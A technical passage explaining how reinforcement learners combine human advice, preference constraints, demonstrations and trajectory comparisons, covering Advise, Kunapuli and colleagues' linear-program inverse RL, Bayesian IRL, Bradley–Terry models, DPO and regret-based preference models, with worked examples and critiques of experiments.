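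PGPlanner combines its roll-outs with advice in the same way, although Das and colleagues arrived at their formula differently. Each net statement in favour of a method multiplies that method's weight by $e$, about 2.72. Under the assumptions of Griffith and colleagues, this is the right factor for an expert who is correct 73% of the time.

Griffith and colleagues compared Advise with three methods that turn labels into rewards, using small versions of two video games. Reward shaping adds these rewards to those of the game. Action biasing uses them only when choosing an action, and control sharing sometimes chooses the action from the feedback alone. In the table, 0 is the performance of a learner without feedback and 1 is the maximum possible.

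| Method | Pac-Man, perfect feedback | Frogger, perfect feedback | Pac-Man, imperfect feedback | Frogger, imperfect feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advise | 0.77 | 0.45 | 0.13 | 0.22 |
| Action biasing | 0.58 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| Reward shaping | 0.54 | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.05 |
| Control sharing | 0.34 | 0.07 | −0.18 | 0.01 |

Perfect feedback means a correct label after every action. Imperfect feedback means a label after half of the actions, with 80% of labels correct. The researchers also ran four tests with other kinds of degraded feedback. Advise had the best result in three of those, and in six of the eight tests overall. In its worst test, Advise fell slightly below the learner without feedback, at −0.01, while control sharing fell to −2.87. In a larger version of Frogger with 33,360 states, the other methods had almost no effect because the researchers had set the feedback's influence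 to fade at a rate that suited the small game. Advise, which has no such rate, still helped.

The comparison favoured Advise in one respect, because the researchers gave it the true value of $C$, whereas they had tuned the other methods for perfect feedback and kept the same settings when the feedback got worse. In a separate test, they gave Advise wrong estimates of $C$ when the true value was 0.8. An estimate of 0.55 made it almost ignore the feedback. An estimate of 1 sped up learning in these games but is dangerous in general, because a single mistaken "wrong" from the teacher then rules out an action.

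The teacher was a program that looked up correct actions in a table, so these results do not show how well people would give such feedback. The assumption of a single optimal action was also false in some states of the games, which had several equally good actions, so the researchers subtracted 10 points from all but one of these actions to make it true. A preference statement could instead have put all the good actions in the preferred set.

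## Preferred and avoided actions in inverse reinforcement learning

An inverse reinforcement learner receives no rewards, so it cannot learn from experience that advice was wrong. It has only the demonstrations and the expert's statements, and it looks for a reward function that accounts for both. Kunapuli and colleagues do this by adding preferences to a linear program, an optimisation problem with a linear objective and linear constraints. They took the original program, with small changes, from *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*.

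### From a demonstrated policy to a reward

If the reward depends only on the state, every action available in a state earns the same immediate reward, so the best action is the one whose next state has the highest expected value. Oh's lecture slides, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, reduce the proof to this step.

Let $P_a$ be the table of transition probabilities for action $a$, with one row for each current state and one column for each next state. Let $P_*$ be the same table for the demonstrator's behaviour. The values of the states under that behaviour satisfy $v=r+\gamma P_*v$, and solving for $v$ gives

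$$v=(I-\gamma P_*)^{-1}r=Br$$

The entry of $B$ in row $i$ and column $j$ is the discounted number of times the demonstrator can expect to be in state $j$ after starting in state $i$. The demonstrator's behaviour is optimal exactly when no other action leads to better states on average:

$$(P_*-P_a)Br\ge 0\quad\text{for every action }a$$

The demonstrations determine $P_*$ and therefore $B$, so only the rewards $r$ are unknown, and the condition is linear in them.

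For example, an agent in either of two states, with rewards $r_1$ and $r_2$, can stay or switch to the other, and the discount factor is 0.5. The demonstrator switches out of state 1 and stays in state 2. Under this policy, state 1 has value $r_1+r_2$ and state 2 has value $2r_2$, so the optimality inequalities for both states reduce to $r_2\ge r_1$. The reward pairs $(r_1, r_2) = (0, 1)$, $(0, 100)$, $(7, 8)$ and $(5, 5)$ all fit this behaviour.

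### Why so many rewards fit

A reward of zero everywhere also fits whatever the demonstrator does, because it makes every policy optimal, as Jordan Alexander explains in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) traces the problem to actions that the demonstrator never takes, since these might be just as good as the ones taken. The demonstrator in the example never stays in state 1. If a learner assumes that the demonstrator uses every optimal action, staying there must be worse, so $r_2$ must be strictly larger than $r_1$. This excludes a reward of zero everywhere but doesn't determine how much larger $r_2$ is.

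More detailed data on behaviour doesn't fully determine the reward either. Some learners assume that a demonstrator takes each action with a probability that depends on the action's value. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) presents a 2002 result by Magnac and Thesmar that, for such demonstrators, even the exact probabilities determine the reward only up to a state-dependent potential, like those used in reward shaping, which can't be detected from behaviour. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adds that if the reward also depends on the next state, it can be shifted among the possible next states as long as the average stays the same.

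The choice between rewards that fit the demonstrations starts to matter when the environment changes. Suppose that switching out of state 1 now carries a penalty of 5. If the rewards for states 1 and 2 are 0 and 1, an agent in state 1 gains only 1 by moving to state 2, so it should stay. If they are 0 and 100, it gains 100 and should move. Demonstrations recorded when switching had no penalty do not show which rewards are right. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, divide existing methods by how they deal with this problem. Some pick any reward that fits, which often fails in the new environment. Others prepare for the worst reward that fits, which can be too cautious, or average over all of them, which requires deciding how likely each one is.

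Ng and Russell's remedy was to prefer rewards that clearly separate the demonstrator's actions from the alternatives, and to keep the rewards small. In the version that Kunapuli and colleagues use, the program solves

$$\max_{r,\xi}\;-\sum_i|r_i|+\lambda_t\sum_i\xi_i$$

subject to

$$(P_*^i-P_a^i)Br\ge\xi_i,\qquad \xi_i\ge 0,\qquad |r_i|\le r_{\max}$$

where $P^i$ is row $i$ of a table. The slack variable $\xi_i$ measures how far the demonstrated action in state $i$ is ahead of the next best. The weight $\lambda_t$ determines how much this lead counts against the size of the rewards, and the limit $r_{\max}$ stops the program from increasing the lead forever. The penalty on size tends to set most rewards to exactly zero.

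In the two-state example, the lead is $r_2-r_1$ in both states, so the objective is $-|r_1|-|r_2|+2\lambda_t(r_2-r_1)$. If $\lambda_t$ is above 0.5, the solution is $r_1=-r_{\max}$ and $r_2=r_{\max}$. If it is below 0.5, both rewards are zero. The demonstrations are the same in each case, so whether the program yields nonzero rewards depends on the weight the user chooses.

### Adding the expert's preferences

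Kunapuli and colleagues add their pairwise constraints to this program. For a preferred action $a$ and an avoided action $a'$ in state $j$, the constraint is

$$(P_a^j-P_{a'}^j)Br\ge\zeta_j+\delta_j,\qquad \zeta_j\ge 0$$

The left side is the difference between the two Q-values, apart from a factor of $\gamma$ that the paper leaves out. The slack variable $\zeta_j$ measures the preferred action's lead, and the program adds $\lambda_a\sum_j\zeta_j$ to the objective to favor larger leads. The expert sets the margin $\delta_j$, which is the smallest lead allowed. A positive margin makes the advice stricter, and a negative one allows limited violations of it.

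The program also drops the requirement that $\xi_i$ be at least zero, so its solution can be a reward under which some of the demonstrator's actions were mistakes. This must be possible if the advice contradicts those actions.

The expert can compare states instead of actions. A preference for state $s$ over state $s'$ requires $v(s)-v(s')\ge\zeta_j+\delta_j$, or in terms of the rewards

$$(B_s-B_{s'})r\ge\zeta_j+\delta_j$$

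where $B_s$ is the row of $B$ for state $s$. A third version compares immediate rewards, with $r(s)-r(s')\ge\zeta_j+\delta_j$. A rule that drivers may turn right but not left at a red light is easiest to state about actions. Advice to keep away from part of a terrain is easier to state about states.

All three versions were tested on a ten-by-ten grid, with a demonstrator who moved at random. The action advice was to move north-east in the nine diagonal cells before the goal. The state advice was to prefer each of these cells to the cell directly above it and the cell to its right. Both kinds of advice produced sensible rewards, and those from the state advice distinguished better between cells.

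The reward advice was that rewards should rise along the diagonal, with a margin of $0.15\,r_{\max}$ between neighbouring cells. The learned rewards followed this advice precisely, rising from $-r_{\max}$ at the start to $r_{\max}$ at the goal, but they produced a worse agent. On the early diagonal cells, where the reward was negative, the agent would step off the diagonal and take longer to reach the goal. A margin above about $0.22\,r_{\max}$ would leave the program with no solution, because the nine increases along the ten diagonal cells must fit between $-r_{\max}$ and $r_{\max}$.

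### When advice outweighs a random demonstrator

The two-state world shows how the weights interact. Suppose the demonstrator now chooses between staying and switching by tossing a coin. From either state, the average value of the next state is $(v_1+v_2)/2$, so

$$v_1=r_1+0.5\,\frac{v_1+v_2}{2},\qquad v_2=r_2+0.5\,\frac{v_1+v_2}{2}$$

Subtracting the first equation from the second gives $v_2-v_1=r_2-r_1$. Call this difference $d$.

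In state 1, the coin toss leads to an average value that is $d/2$ higher than staying would give and $d/2$ lower than switching would give. $\xi_1$ can be at most the smaller of these two differences, which is $-|d|/2$, and the same bound applies to $\xi_2$. The original program requires both to be at least zero, so $d$ must be zero. Because the program also penalizes large rewards, it returns a reward of zero everywhere.

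Now an expert says that switching is better than staying in state 1. Switching leads to state 2 and staying leads to state 1, so the constraint is $v_2-v_1\ge\zeta+\delta$. If $\delta$ is zero, this becomes

$$r_2-r_1\ge\zeta$$

The program will set $\zeta$ as high as it can, which is $d$. The two demonstration slacks add up to $-d$. The smallest rewards that differ by $d$ have absolute values that also add up to $d$, for example $-d/2$ and $d/2$. The objective is therefore

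$$-d-\lambda_t d+\lambda_a d=(\lambda_a-\lambda_t-1)\,d$$

The learned reward is nonzero only if $\lambda_a$ exceeds $\lambda_t+1$. With a demonstration weight of 10, an advice weight of 10.9 leaves the reward at zero, while a weight of 11.1 moves the rewards to their limits, $-r_{\max}$ and $r_{\max}$. Including the missing factor of $\gamma$ in both kinds of constraint would raise the threshold to $\lambda_t+2$. A positive margin would force $d$ to be at least $\delta$ whatever the weights are.

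Advice needs a larger weight to outweigh a demonstrator who disagrees with it. Suppose the demonstrator always stays in state 1 and always returns to it from state 2. Each demonstration slack is now $-d$ instead of $-d/2$, so the advice weight has to exceed $2\lambda_t+1$. Below this threshold, the constraint still requires $r_2\ge r_1$ because $\zeta$ cannot be negative, so the program cannot return a reward that favors the demonstrator's actions. It returns a reward of zero, which gives the agent no reason to prefer either action.

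Kunapuli and colleagues describe their learner as trading off the demonstrator against the expert, depending on who is more accurate. But the user sets the weights, so they do not measure accuracy. And when $\delta$ is zero, as in all the experiments in their four test domains, the demonstrations can reduce the advice to a tie but never reverse it. They can reverse it only if the expert chooses a negative margin or the designer lets $\zeta$ be negative. With a margin of $-0.1$ and a demonstration weight of 10, the program would follow the demonstrator for any advice weight below 19. Kunapuli and colleagues suggest allowing a negative $\zeta$ for a related case, in which the advice contradicts itself by placing the same two states in both sets. If $\zeta$ cannot be negative, the program has to give those states equal values.

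Bad demonstrators can also make correct advice inconsistent with the correct reward. $B$ describes the demonstrator's behaviour, so the program interprets "crossing is better" as a claim about someone who crosses and then carries on as the demonstrator would. Suppose an agent can go home, which is worth 0, or step onto a narrow bridge. Reaching the other side is worth 10 and falling off is worth −20. An expert who knows that a careful walker will not fall recommends the bridge. A demonstrator who moves at random falls half the time, so the bridge is worth −5 to that demonstrator. The program then has to change the reward to fit the advice, perhaps by adding a bonus for standing on the bridge. An agent that learns this reward may linger on the bridge to collect the bonus.

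### Experiments in four domains

Kunapuli and colleagues tested the method in four simulated domains. In Wumpus World, the agent crosses a five-by-five grid with four pits. In Sailing, it steers a boat across a lake in changeable wind. In Traffic Signals, it controls the lights at two junctions, one of them near a highway. In Driving, it overtakes slower cars. After the program had learned a reward, the agent computed the best policy for that reward and followed it.

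| Domain | States | Actions | Pieces of action advice | Share of states with action advice | Pieces of state advice | Pieces of reward advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wumpus World | 25 | 4 | 8 | 32% | 2 | 1 |
| Sailing | 51 | 4 | 23 | 45% | 3 | 3 |
| Traffic Signals | 256 | 16 | 45 | 18% | 2 | none |
| Driving | 400 | 3 | 37 | 9% | 2 | 2 |

Agents with advice did better than agents without it in every domain. In Wumpus World, the agent that learned from demonstrations alone never reached the goal more than 50% of the time, however many demonstrations it had. Agents with advice came close to optimal behaviour, and the one with state preferences needed few demonstrations. In Sailing, the agent without advice eventually learned to sail optimally, so advice only reduced the number of demonstrations needed.

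The paper describes these as small amounts of targeted advice. That is fair for Driving, but in Sailing the expert advised on nearly half of the states, and the advice included the shortest route across the lake in still air. The state advice in Wumpus World was that the goal should have the highest value and the pits should be worth less than other squares, which is most of what anyone would write in a reward function for this task. The paper mentions no outside experts, so the researchers probably wrote the advice themselves.

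State preferences produced better results than action preferences in three of the four domains, and the researchers conclude that they seem more natural and useful. One reason is that a piece of state advice can cover many states. In Wumpus World, preferring the goal to the other 24 squares makes 24 comparisons, and preferring the 21 safe squares to the four pits makes another 84. The expert needs only two sentences to give all 108, while the eight pieces of action advice make 32 comparisons at most. The experiment doesn't show that a comparison between states is more useful than one between actions. In Traffic Signals, the set of avoided states was so large that the researchers had to sample from it to keep the program manageable.

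The weight given to advice also differed, which could have affected which type of advice performed better. In Traffic Signals, state advice had 100 times the weight of the demonstrations, while action advice had 10 times. In Driving, the one domain where action preferences did best, all advice had a tenth of the weight of the demonstrations.

To see how much the weights matter, the researchers varied both between 1/32 and 32 on the ten-by-ten grid, with a demonstrator who made random moves 30% of the time. Very small weights gave useless rewards, either zero or the same number everywhere. Between 0.5 and 8, the agent's behaviour hardly changed. This is reassuring only when the two sources mostly agree, as they did here because the demonstrator's other moves were correct. The two-state example suggests that the weights matter far more when the sources conflict. In three of the four domains,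 the researchers also used weights of 100 or 1,000, well above the range they had tested.

### Noisy demonstrations, and missing or wrong advice

In Wumpus World and Driving, 0%, 15% or 30% of the demonstrator's actions were replaced with random ones, and the learner received no advice. Replacing even 15% made the learned behaviour clearly worse, because the learner assumes that the demonstrator acts optimally. A demonstrator who sometimes stays in state 1 and sometimes switches can be optimal only if the two actions are equally good. If the demonstrator made random mistakes in every state, all actions would therefore have to be equally good everywhere, and only rewards from which the agent learns nothing would explain the behaviour exactly.

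Odom and Natarajan point out that this noise was random, whereas they expect people to make systematic errors. A driver who rolls through one stop sign will probably roll through most of them. Systematic errors are harder for a learner to detect because a consistent mistake looks the same as a preference.

A second test used perfect demonstrations and imperfect state advice. In this test, 10% of the states in the preferred or avoided sets were either dropped or altered so that the advice was wrong. The learner performed fairly well with missing advice because it could recover some of the information from the demonstrations. Wrong advice reduced performance more in both domains.

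This difference comes from the form of the constraints. Dropping a state removes some constraints, but the demonstrations can still supply the missing information. Wrong advice adds constraints that no number of perfect demonstrations can overturn. At best, the demonstrations make the compared states equal in value. In Wumpus World, dropping one safe square from the preferred set removes four comparisons, one with each pit. Moving it to the avoided set removes the same four and adds 20 new ones, which require the square to be worth no more than any other safe square. If the square is next to the goal, most of those 20 are false.

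The authors conclude that their method can handle noise in both the demonstrations and the advice. However, they tested wrong advice only with perfect demonstrations, which best offset its effects. A learner with poor demonstrations relies more on the expert's advice, so the same mistakes would probably harm its performance more.

### States that nobody demonstrates

A competent demonstrator keeps away from pits and the edge of the road, so the demonstrations don't show what to do there. An agent that learns from them may still end up beside a pit, for instance if the wind or another car pushes it off course. Experiments in Wumpus World and Driving tested this case by giving action advice only for states that the demonstrator never visited. The advice was compared with two ways of guessing what the demonstrator would do in those states. One assumed that the demonstrator would choose evenly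 among all actions, and the other picked an action at random and assumed that the demonstrator would favour it. Advice did significantly better than both guesses in both domains.

These guesses are weak baselines because each adds false evidence. In the two-state example, a demonstrator who tosses a coin makes the inferred values of the two states closer. Assuming coin tosses in an unvisited state has the same effect, so a lack of information about the pit becomes evidence that falling in would not matter. The second guess is worse when it happens to pick the action that leads into the pit. Leaving unvisited states out of the demonstration constraints would have made the comparison fairer. Lazzati and Metelli define the set of fitting rewards this way, with constraints only from states the demonstrator can reach.

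Advice should help most in states the demonstrator never visited, even against a better competitor. It is the only evidence there, so it has no demonstrations to outweigh. In the two-state example, removing the random demonstrator's constraints lowers the threshold for the advice weight from $\lambda_t+1$ to 1. In states where the demonstrator has acted well, advice mostly repeats what the learner can already see.

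Kunapuli and colleagues have the expert give all the advice upfront, so the expert still has to know which states the demonstrations miss. In ADVISE, a later system by Odom and Natarajan, the learner chooses which states to ask about.

### Later linear programs

The more recent *A Unified Linear Programming Framework for Offline Reward Learning from Human Demonstrations* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) keeps the linear program but narrows down the reward by combining demonstrations with comparisons between whole trajectories. If a person prefers one trajectory to another, the program requires the first to have the higher total reward. People sometimes contradict themselves, and the only reward that satisfies contradictory comparisons may be zero, so the program allows each comparison to fail by up to a fixed amount. If the person can say that one trajectory is clearly better, the program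 can require a minimum gap between the total rewards, which excludes zero just as a positive $\delta$ does.

They tested this in randomly generated problems with ten states and two actions. Adding comparisons to the demonstrations made behaviour more accurate, and answers that also gave the strength of the preference helped more than those that only named the better trajectory. However, stating how much better one trajectory is brings back some of the difficulty that preferences were meant to avoid. A program supplied the answers, so the experiment doesn't show whether people could give them reliably.

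Another approach replaces the expert with several imperfect demonstrators. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) requires a limit on how far each demonstrator's behaviour falls short of the best possible. Each limit becomes a linear constraint on the reward, and the method keeps only the rewards that satisfy every constraint. Adding a demonstrator can only shrink this set. A constant reward always satisfies the constraints, so the method chooses the reward that best separates the demonstrators from a deliberately poor policy, such as acting at random.

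They prove that the demonstrators together can identify suitable rewards even if none of them is close to optimal, provided that they cover enough of the task between them. In one experiment, a 20-by-20 grid had 20 hidden portals, and each demonstrator knew about only one. The researchers measured how far the true best policy fell short of the optimum under the learned reward, where 0 is ideal. The shortfall was 0.389 with one demonstrator and 0.043 with 20. With a standard method that fits one reward to all the demonstrations at once, the shortfall only fell from 0.564 to 0.550. In a second experiment, five demonstrators each knew how to use one of five arithmetic tools. A small language model trained on all five scored the correct sequence of tool calls above a nearly correct one 75% of the time, compared with 64% when trained on one.

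Somebody has to supply the numerical limits, and the authors suggest tuning them by trial and error when nobody knows them. Adding demonstrators also does not help with a pit that all of them avoid. The authors propose a penalty on rewards that make unobserved actions look optimal. This would keep the agent out of the pit, but it would also discourage a good shortcut that no demonstrator had found. An expert who knows the terrain could put the pit in the avoided set and the shortcut in the preferred set.

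## Learning rewards from demonstrations and comparisons treated as noisy choices

A linear program treats each demonstrated action or piece of advice as a constraint on the reward, so a single mistake by a demonstrator counts as evidence that two actions are equally good. The alternative is to assume that people choose better options more often than worse ones. A mistake then makes some rewards less probable without ruling them out.

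### Softmax choice

The usual way to express this assumption is the softmax rule, which gives the probability of choosing action $a$ in state $s$ as

$$\pi_\eta(a\mid s)=\frac{e^{\eta Q^*(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'}e^{\eta Q^*(s,a')}}$$

Here $Q^*(s,a)$ is the Q-value of taking action $a$ and behaving optimally afterwards. $\eta$ measures how reliably the person picks the best action. When it is zero the choice is random, and when it is large the person almost always chooses the best action. For any $\eta$ above zero, the person is more likely to choose an action with a slightly lower Q-value than the best than one with a much lower Q-value. PGPlanner uses the same formula to turn its methods' scores into probabilities.

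In the two-state world of the last section, an agent can stay or switch, and the discount factor is 0.5. If the rewards are 0 in state 1 and 1 in state 2, ending up in state 2 is worth 0.5 more than ending up in state 1, wherever the agent starts. A demonstrator with $\eta=2$ makes the better choice 73% of the time, and one with $\eta=10$ makes it 99% of the time.

Suppose a learner observes ten choices, eight leading to state 2 and two to state 1, and initially assigns equal probability to two possible rewards, (0, 1) and (1, 0). With $\eta=2$, each choice of state 2 multiplies the odds of (0, 1) over (1, 0) by 2.72, and each choice of state 1 divides them by the same factor. The ten choices together multiply the odds by about 403, so the learner assigns (0, 1) a probability of 99.8%.

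### Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning

Ramachandran and Amir introduced Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning in 2007, and Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis generalised it by treating the problem as preference elicitation. The decision maker is the demonstrator, whose hidden utility is the discounted sum of rewards, and the learner knows how the environment works. Its prior has two parts: a probability distribution over reward functions and, for each reward function, a distribution over policies. The distribution over policies allows for a demonstrator who acts suboptimally. In the paper's main version, the demonstrator follows the softmax rule with an unknown $\eta$, so the posterior probability of a reward function $\rho$ given demonstrations $D$ is

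$$p(\rho\mid D)\;\propto\;p(\rho)\int p(\eta)\prod_t \pi_{\rho,\eta}(a_t\mid s_t)\,d\eta$$

A reward function is therefore more probable if it was plausible before the demonstrations and if someone pursuing it with a plausible level of reliability would have taken the demonstrated actions. The environment's transition probabilities cancel out because they are the same for every candidate reward.

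The program cannot compute this for every possible reward function, so it draws samples with the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm:

1. Draw a reward function and a value of $\eta$ from their priors.
2. Solve the MDP for that reward and work out the softmax policy.
3. Calculate the probability that this policy would produce the demonstrated actions.
4. If this probability is higher than the current sample's, move to the new sample. Otherwise, move with a probability equal to the ratio of the two, and count the current sample again if the move fails.

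If the current sample gives the demonstrations a probability of 0.004 and the new one gives 0.001, the program moves to the new sample a quarter of the time. Over many rounds, it visits each region of rewards roughly in proportion to its posterior probability. Step 3 of the printed algorithm also divides by the prior density, which would cancel the prior. This doesn't affect the rewards, whose prior was uniform, but it would remove the prior on $\eta$. A second sampler also estimates the sequence of rewards that the demonstrator received.

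Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis criticise the 2007 method's formula as ad hoc. As they present it, the formula multiplies $e^{\eta Q^*}$ over the demonstrated actions but does not divide by the alternatives in each state. It would therefore favour rewards of (7, 8) over (0, 1) in the two-state world only because they are larger, although both predict the same choices.

### How a learner can outperform its demonstrator

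Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis tested their samplers on randomly generated MDPs and mazes, averaging results over 100 runs. They measured how far each learned policy fell short of the best policy under the demonstrator's true reward. The basic sampler outperformed the demonstrator in every setting, even when the demonstrator was nearly optimal, and it improved as demonstrations got longer. The sampler that also estimated the reward sequence was less consistent. On average, Ng and Russell's linear program, the 2007 Bayesian method and a game-theoretic method did not outperform the demonstrator.

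The learner can outperform the demonstrator because it separates what the demonstrator wants from how well the demonstrator achieves it. In the two-state world, a demonstrator with $\eta=2$ spends 73% of the time in state 2. A learner that infers state 2 is better goes there and stays. Copying the demonstrator's most frequent action in each state would work equally well here, but not in a maze where the demonstrator visits some cells only once or twice. A learner that infers a reward can use evidence from the rest of the maze to choose actions in those cells.

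The experiment favoured this approach because the demonstrators were programs that followed the same softmax rule the learner assumed. The rule does not account for systematic mistakes. If a driver rolls through every stop sign, the learner infers that the driver sees little value in stopping, and more demonstrations only strengthen that inference.

### Comparing two trajectories

The softmax rule also applies to a person who chooses between two trajectories. Replacing the Q-values with each trajectory's total reward $R(\tau)$, and writing $\beta$ for the person's reliability, gives

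$$P(\tau_1\succ\tau_2)=\frac{e^{\beta R(\tau_1)}}{e^{\beta R(\tau_1)}+e^{\beta R(\tau_2)}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta[R(\tau_1)-R(\tau_2)]}}$$

Dividing the top and bottom by $e^{\beta R(\tau_1)}$ gives the second form, which depends on the two total rewards only through their difference. This is the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952.

Suppose a robot can reach a door in four moves by crossing a rug or in six by going round it. Each move costs 1. Under reward A the rug makes no difference, and under reward B crossing it costs another 5. The robot shows its owner both routes, and the owner prefers going round. With $\beta=0.5$, the belief changes as follows:

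| | Reward A | Reward B |
|---|---|---|
| Total for crossing the rug | −4 | −9 |
| Total for going round | −6 | −6 |
| Probability that the owner prefers going round | 27% | 82% |
| Belief before the answer | 50% | 50% |
| Belief after the answer | 25% | 75% |

If the owner sees the same two routes again and now prefers crossing the rug, the belief in B falls to 43%. It ends up below 50% because the owner's answers would be more evenly divided under A than under B.

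Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) note in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* that constraints are the limiting case in which $\beta$ is infinite. The owner's first answer would then eliminate A and the second would eliminate B. Noisy answers also carry information that a constraint does not, because an owner who goes round 82% of the time reveals how much better that route is for a given $\beta$, without stating a number. This works only if people's error rates depend on how much better one option is than the other.

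### From trajectories back to actions

Jeon and colleagues mention that the options can also be actions, with $Q^*$ in place of the total reward. For a car at a yellow light,

$$P(\text{brake}\succ\text{accelerate})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta[Q^*(s,\text{brake})-Q^*(s,\text{accelerate})]}}$$

When a preference statement has several actions in each set, the learner also needs a rule for calculating the statement's probability. Multiplying the probabilities for every pair would treat one statement about two sets of eight actions as 64 independent answers. A more cautious learner could use the probability that a softmax choice among all the listed actions falls in the preferred set. This corresponds to the looser reading of the statement, which compares the two sets as groups.

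Learning from comparisons of trajectories takes less computation than learning from advice about single actions. For each candidate reward function, the program only has to add up the rewards along each trajectory, but it would have to solve the whole task again to find $Q^*$. However, a comparison of trajectories does not identify the step that made the difference. If two drives differ at ten junctions, the learner needs more comparisons to find out which junction mattered, whereas advice to brake at a yellow light is about a specific decision.

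### Preference-based reinforcement learning

Preference-based reinforcement learning trains agents from such comparisons. Wirth, Akrour and colleagues published a survey of the field in 2017. According to Jeon and colleagues, some methods looked directly for a policy that agreed with the comparisons, and most of those that learned a reward used constraints. Also in 2017, Christiano, Leike and colleagues represented the reward with a deep neural network, and their approach became the standard one. It has two stages. The program first adjusts the network's parameters $\theta$ to minimise

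$$-\sum \log\frac{1}{1+e^{-[R_\theta(\sigma^+)-R_\theta(\sigma^-)]}}$$

where $\sigma^+$ is the preferred segment of a trajectory and $\sigma^-$ is the other one. It then runs ordinary reinforcement learning on the learned reward.

Hejna and Sadigh (2023), in *Inverse Preference Learning*, object that this usually takes thousands of comparisons and can involve training four separate networks, with errors in the reward spreading to the others. Their method removes the reward network by rearranging the Bellman equation:

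$$r(s,a)=Q(s,a)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}[V(s')]$$

In the two-state world with rewards of 0 and 1, switching out of state 1 has a Q-value of 1 and state 2 has a value of 2, so the formula gives $1-0.5\times 2=0$, the correct reward for state 1. The program can therefore put Q-values into the Bradley–Terry model and adjust them to fit the comparisons while improving the policy. It also needs a penalty on large rewards, because adding 1 to every reward leaves the predicted answers unchanged but raises every Q-value in the two-state world by 2. Without the penalty, the Q-values could keep growing.

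On benchmarks with real human feedback, this method performed about as well as more complex ones that use transformers to model the reward, and its results varied less between runs. With small networks it beat standard methods that learn a reward explicitly.

### Direct preference optimisation

In language-model training, the prompt serves as the state and the whole answer as the action. The standard method trains the model to earn a high learned reward, with a penalty of strength $\tau$ for moving away from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, show how direct preference optimisation, which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, skips the reward model. The best policy for this objective has a known form:

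$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\tau}$$

Here $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y)=\tau\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\tau\log Z(x)$$

$Z(x)$ would be very hard to compute because it sums over every possible answer, but it is the same for two answers to the same prompt, so it cancels out of the Bradley–Terry model. The remaining formula depends only on the two models' probabilities. If training doubles the probability of one answer and halves that of another, the implied difference in reward is $\tau\log 4$, and with $\tau=1$ the Bradley–Terry model predicts that people prefer the first answer 80% of the time. Training adjusts the probabilities until such predictions match people's choices. Hejna and Sadigh show that their method reduces to this one when each task consists of a single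 decision.

Liu and colleagues show that if the reward is a weighted sum of features, fitting the Bradley–Terry model is a logistic regression on the difference between two answers' features. They also explain why a reward that predicts people's choices well can still train a bad policy. Training steers the policy towards the answers with the highest estimated rewards, and the model tends to overestimate those rewards. For example, if 100 answers are equally good and the estimates have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 1, the top-scoring answer's reward will be overestimated by about 2.5 on average. Direct preference optimisation avoids a separate reward model but still assumes that a single reward explains people's choices. Liu and colleagues conclude that neither approach is always better, and that an explicit reward model can work better when data are scarce.

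### Do people compare rewards or decisions?

The two-stage method assumes that people prefer the segment that collects more reward, a quantity known as the partial return. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, argue that people judge how far a segment's actions fall short of optimal. They call this shortfall regret:

$$\text{regret}(\sigma)=\sum_t\big[V^*(s_t)-Q^*(s_t,a_t)\big]$$

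Suppose every step has a reward of −1 until a vehicle reaches its goal. In one segment the vehicle moves two steps towards the goal, and in another it moves two steps away. Both segments have a partial return of −2, so the partial-return model predicts a 50:50 split. The first segment has a regret of 0. The second has a regret of 4, because the vehicle used two steps to move away and needs two more to come back. With $\beta=1$, the regret model predicts that 98% of people will prefer the first segment.

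When an expert compares two single actions in the same state, $V^*$ cancels and the regret model becomes the formula above for braking and accelerating. An expert who sorts actions into preferred and avoided sets is therefore comparing decisions, so this dispute mainly concerns people who compare segments.

Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons based on regret are enough to identify the optimal policies, while comparisons based on partial return may not be. For example, changing the reward for each step from −1 to +1 adds the same amount to all segments of equal length, so comparisons of their partial returns stay the same, but the agent now has a reason never to reach the goal. Comparisons based on partial return can also fail when outcomes depend on luck. Suppose a gamble pays 11 or −10 with equal probability, and declining it pays 0. People who reliably prefer the higher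 payoff rank winning above declining and declining above losing. They would give the same ranking if the prize were 9, although taking the gamble would then be a mistake.

The researchers also collected 1,812 preferences from 50 people recruited online, who had learned to steer a delivery van around a ten-by-ten grid. Reaching the destination gave a reward of 50, and hitting a sheep gave −50. The prediction error, measured by log loss, was 0.62 for the partial-return model and 0.57 for the regret model, compared with 0.69 for guessing. The models thus gave people's actual answers a probability of about 54% and 57% respectively (as a geometric mean), so neither predicted them very well. Part of the reason is that people could answer "same", and either model's log loss on those answers is at least 0.69.

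The regret model also learned good behaviour from fewer answers, although both models came close to optimal with enough data. The researchers had even collected some of the comparisons specifically to help the partial-return model, which did worse than a random policy without them.

However, nothing in the van's world happened by chance. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) explain in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* that regret in such a world is equivalent to the change in expected return over a segment. The data therefore support the view that people consider where a segment leads, but cannot show whether they would prefer a good decision with an unlucky outcome to a bad one with a lucky outcome.

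### Why the wrong model often works

*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) offers one explanation of why methods that assume people compare rewards succeed even if people compare decisions. In that case, the methods learn the optimal advantage, $Q^*(s,a)-V^*(s)$, which is zero for the best action in each state and negative for the rest. An agent that treats the advantage as a reward still behaves optimally, and it learns quickly because the best action always has the highest immediate reward. The optimal advantage is also the reward that potential-based shaping produces when each state's potential is its optimal value.

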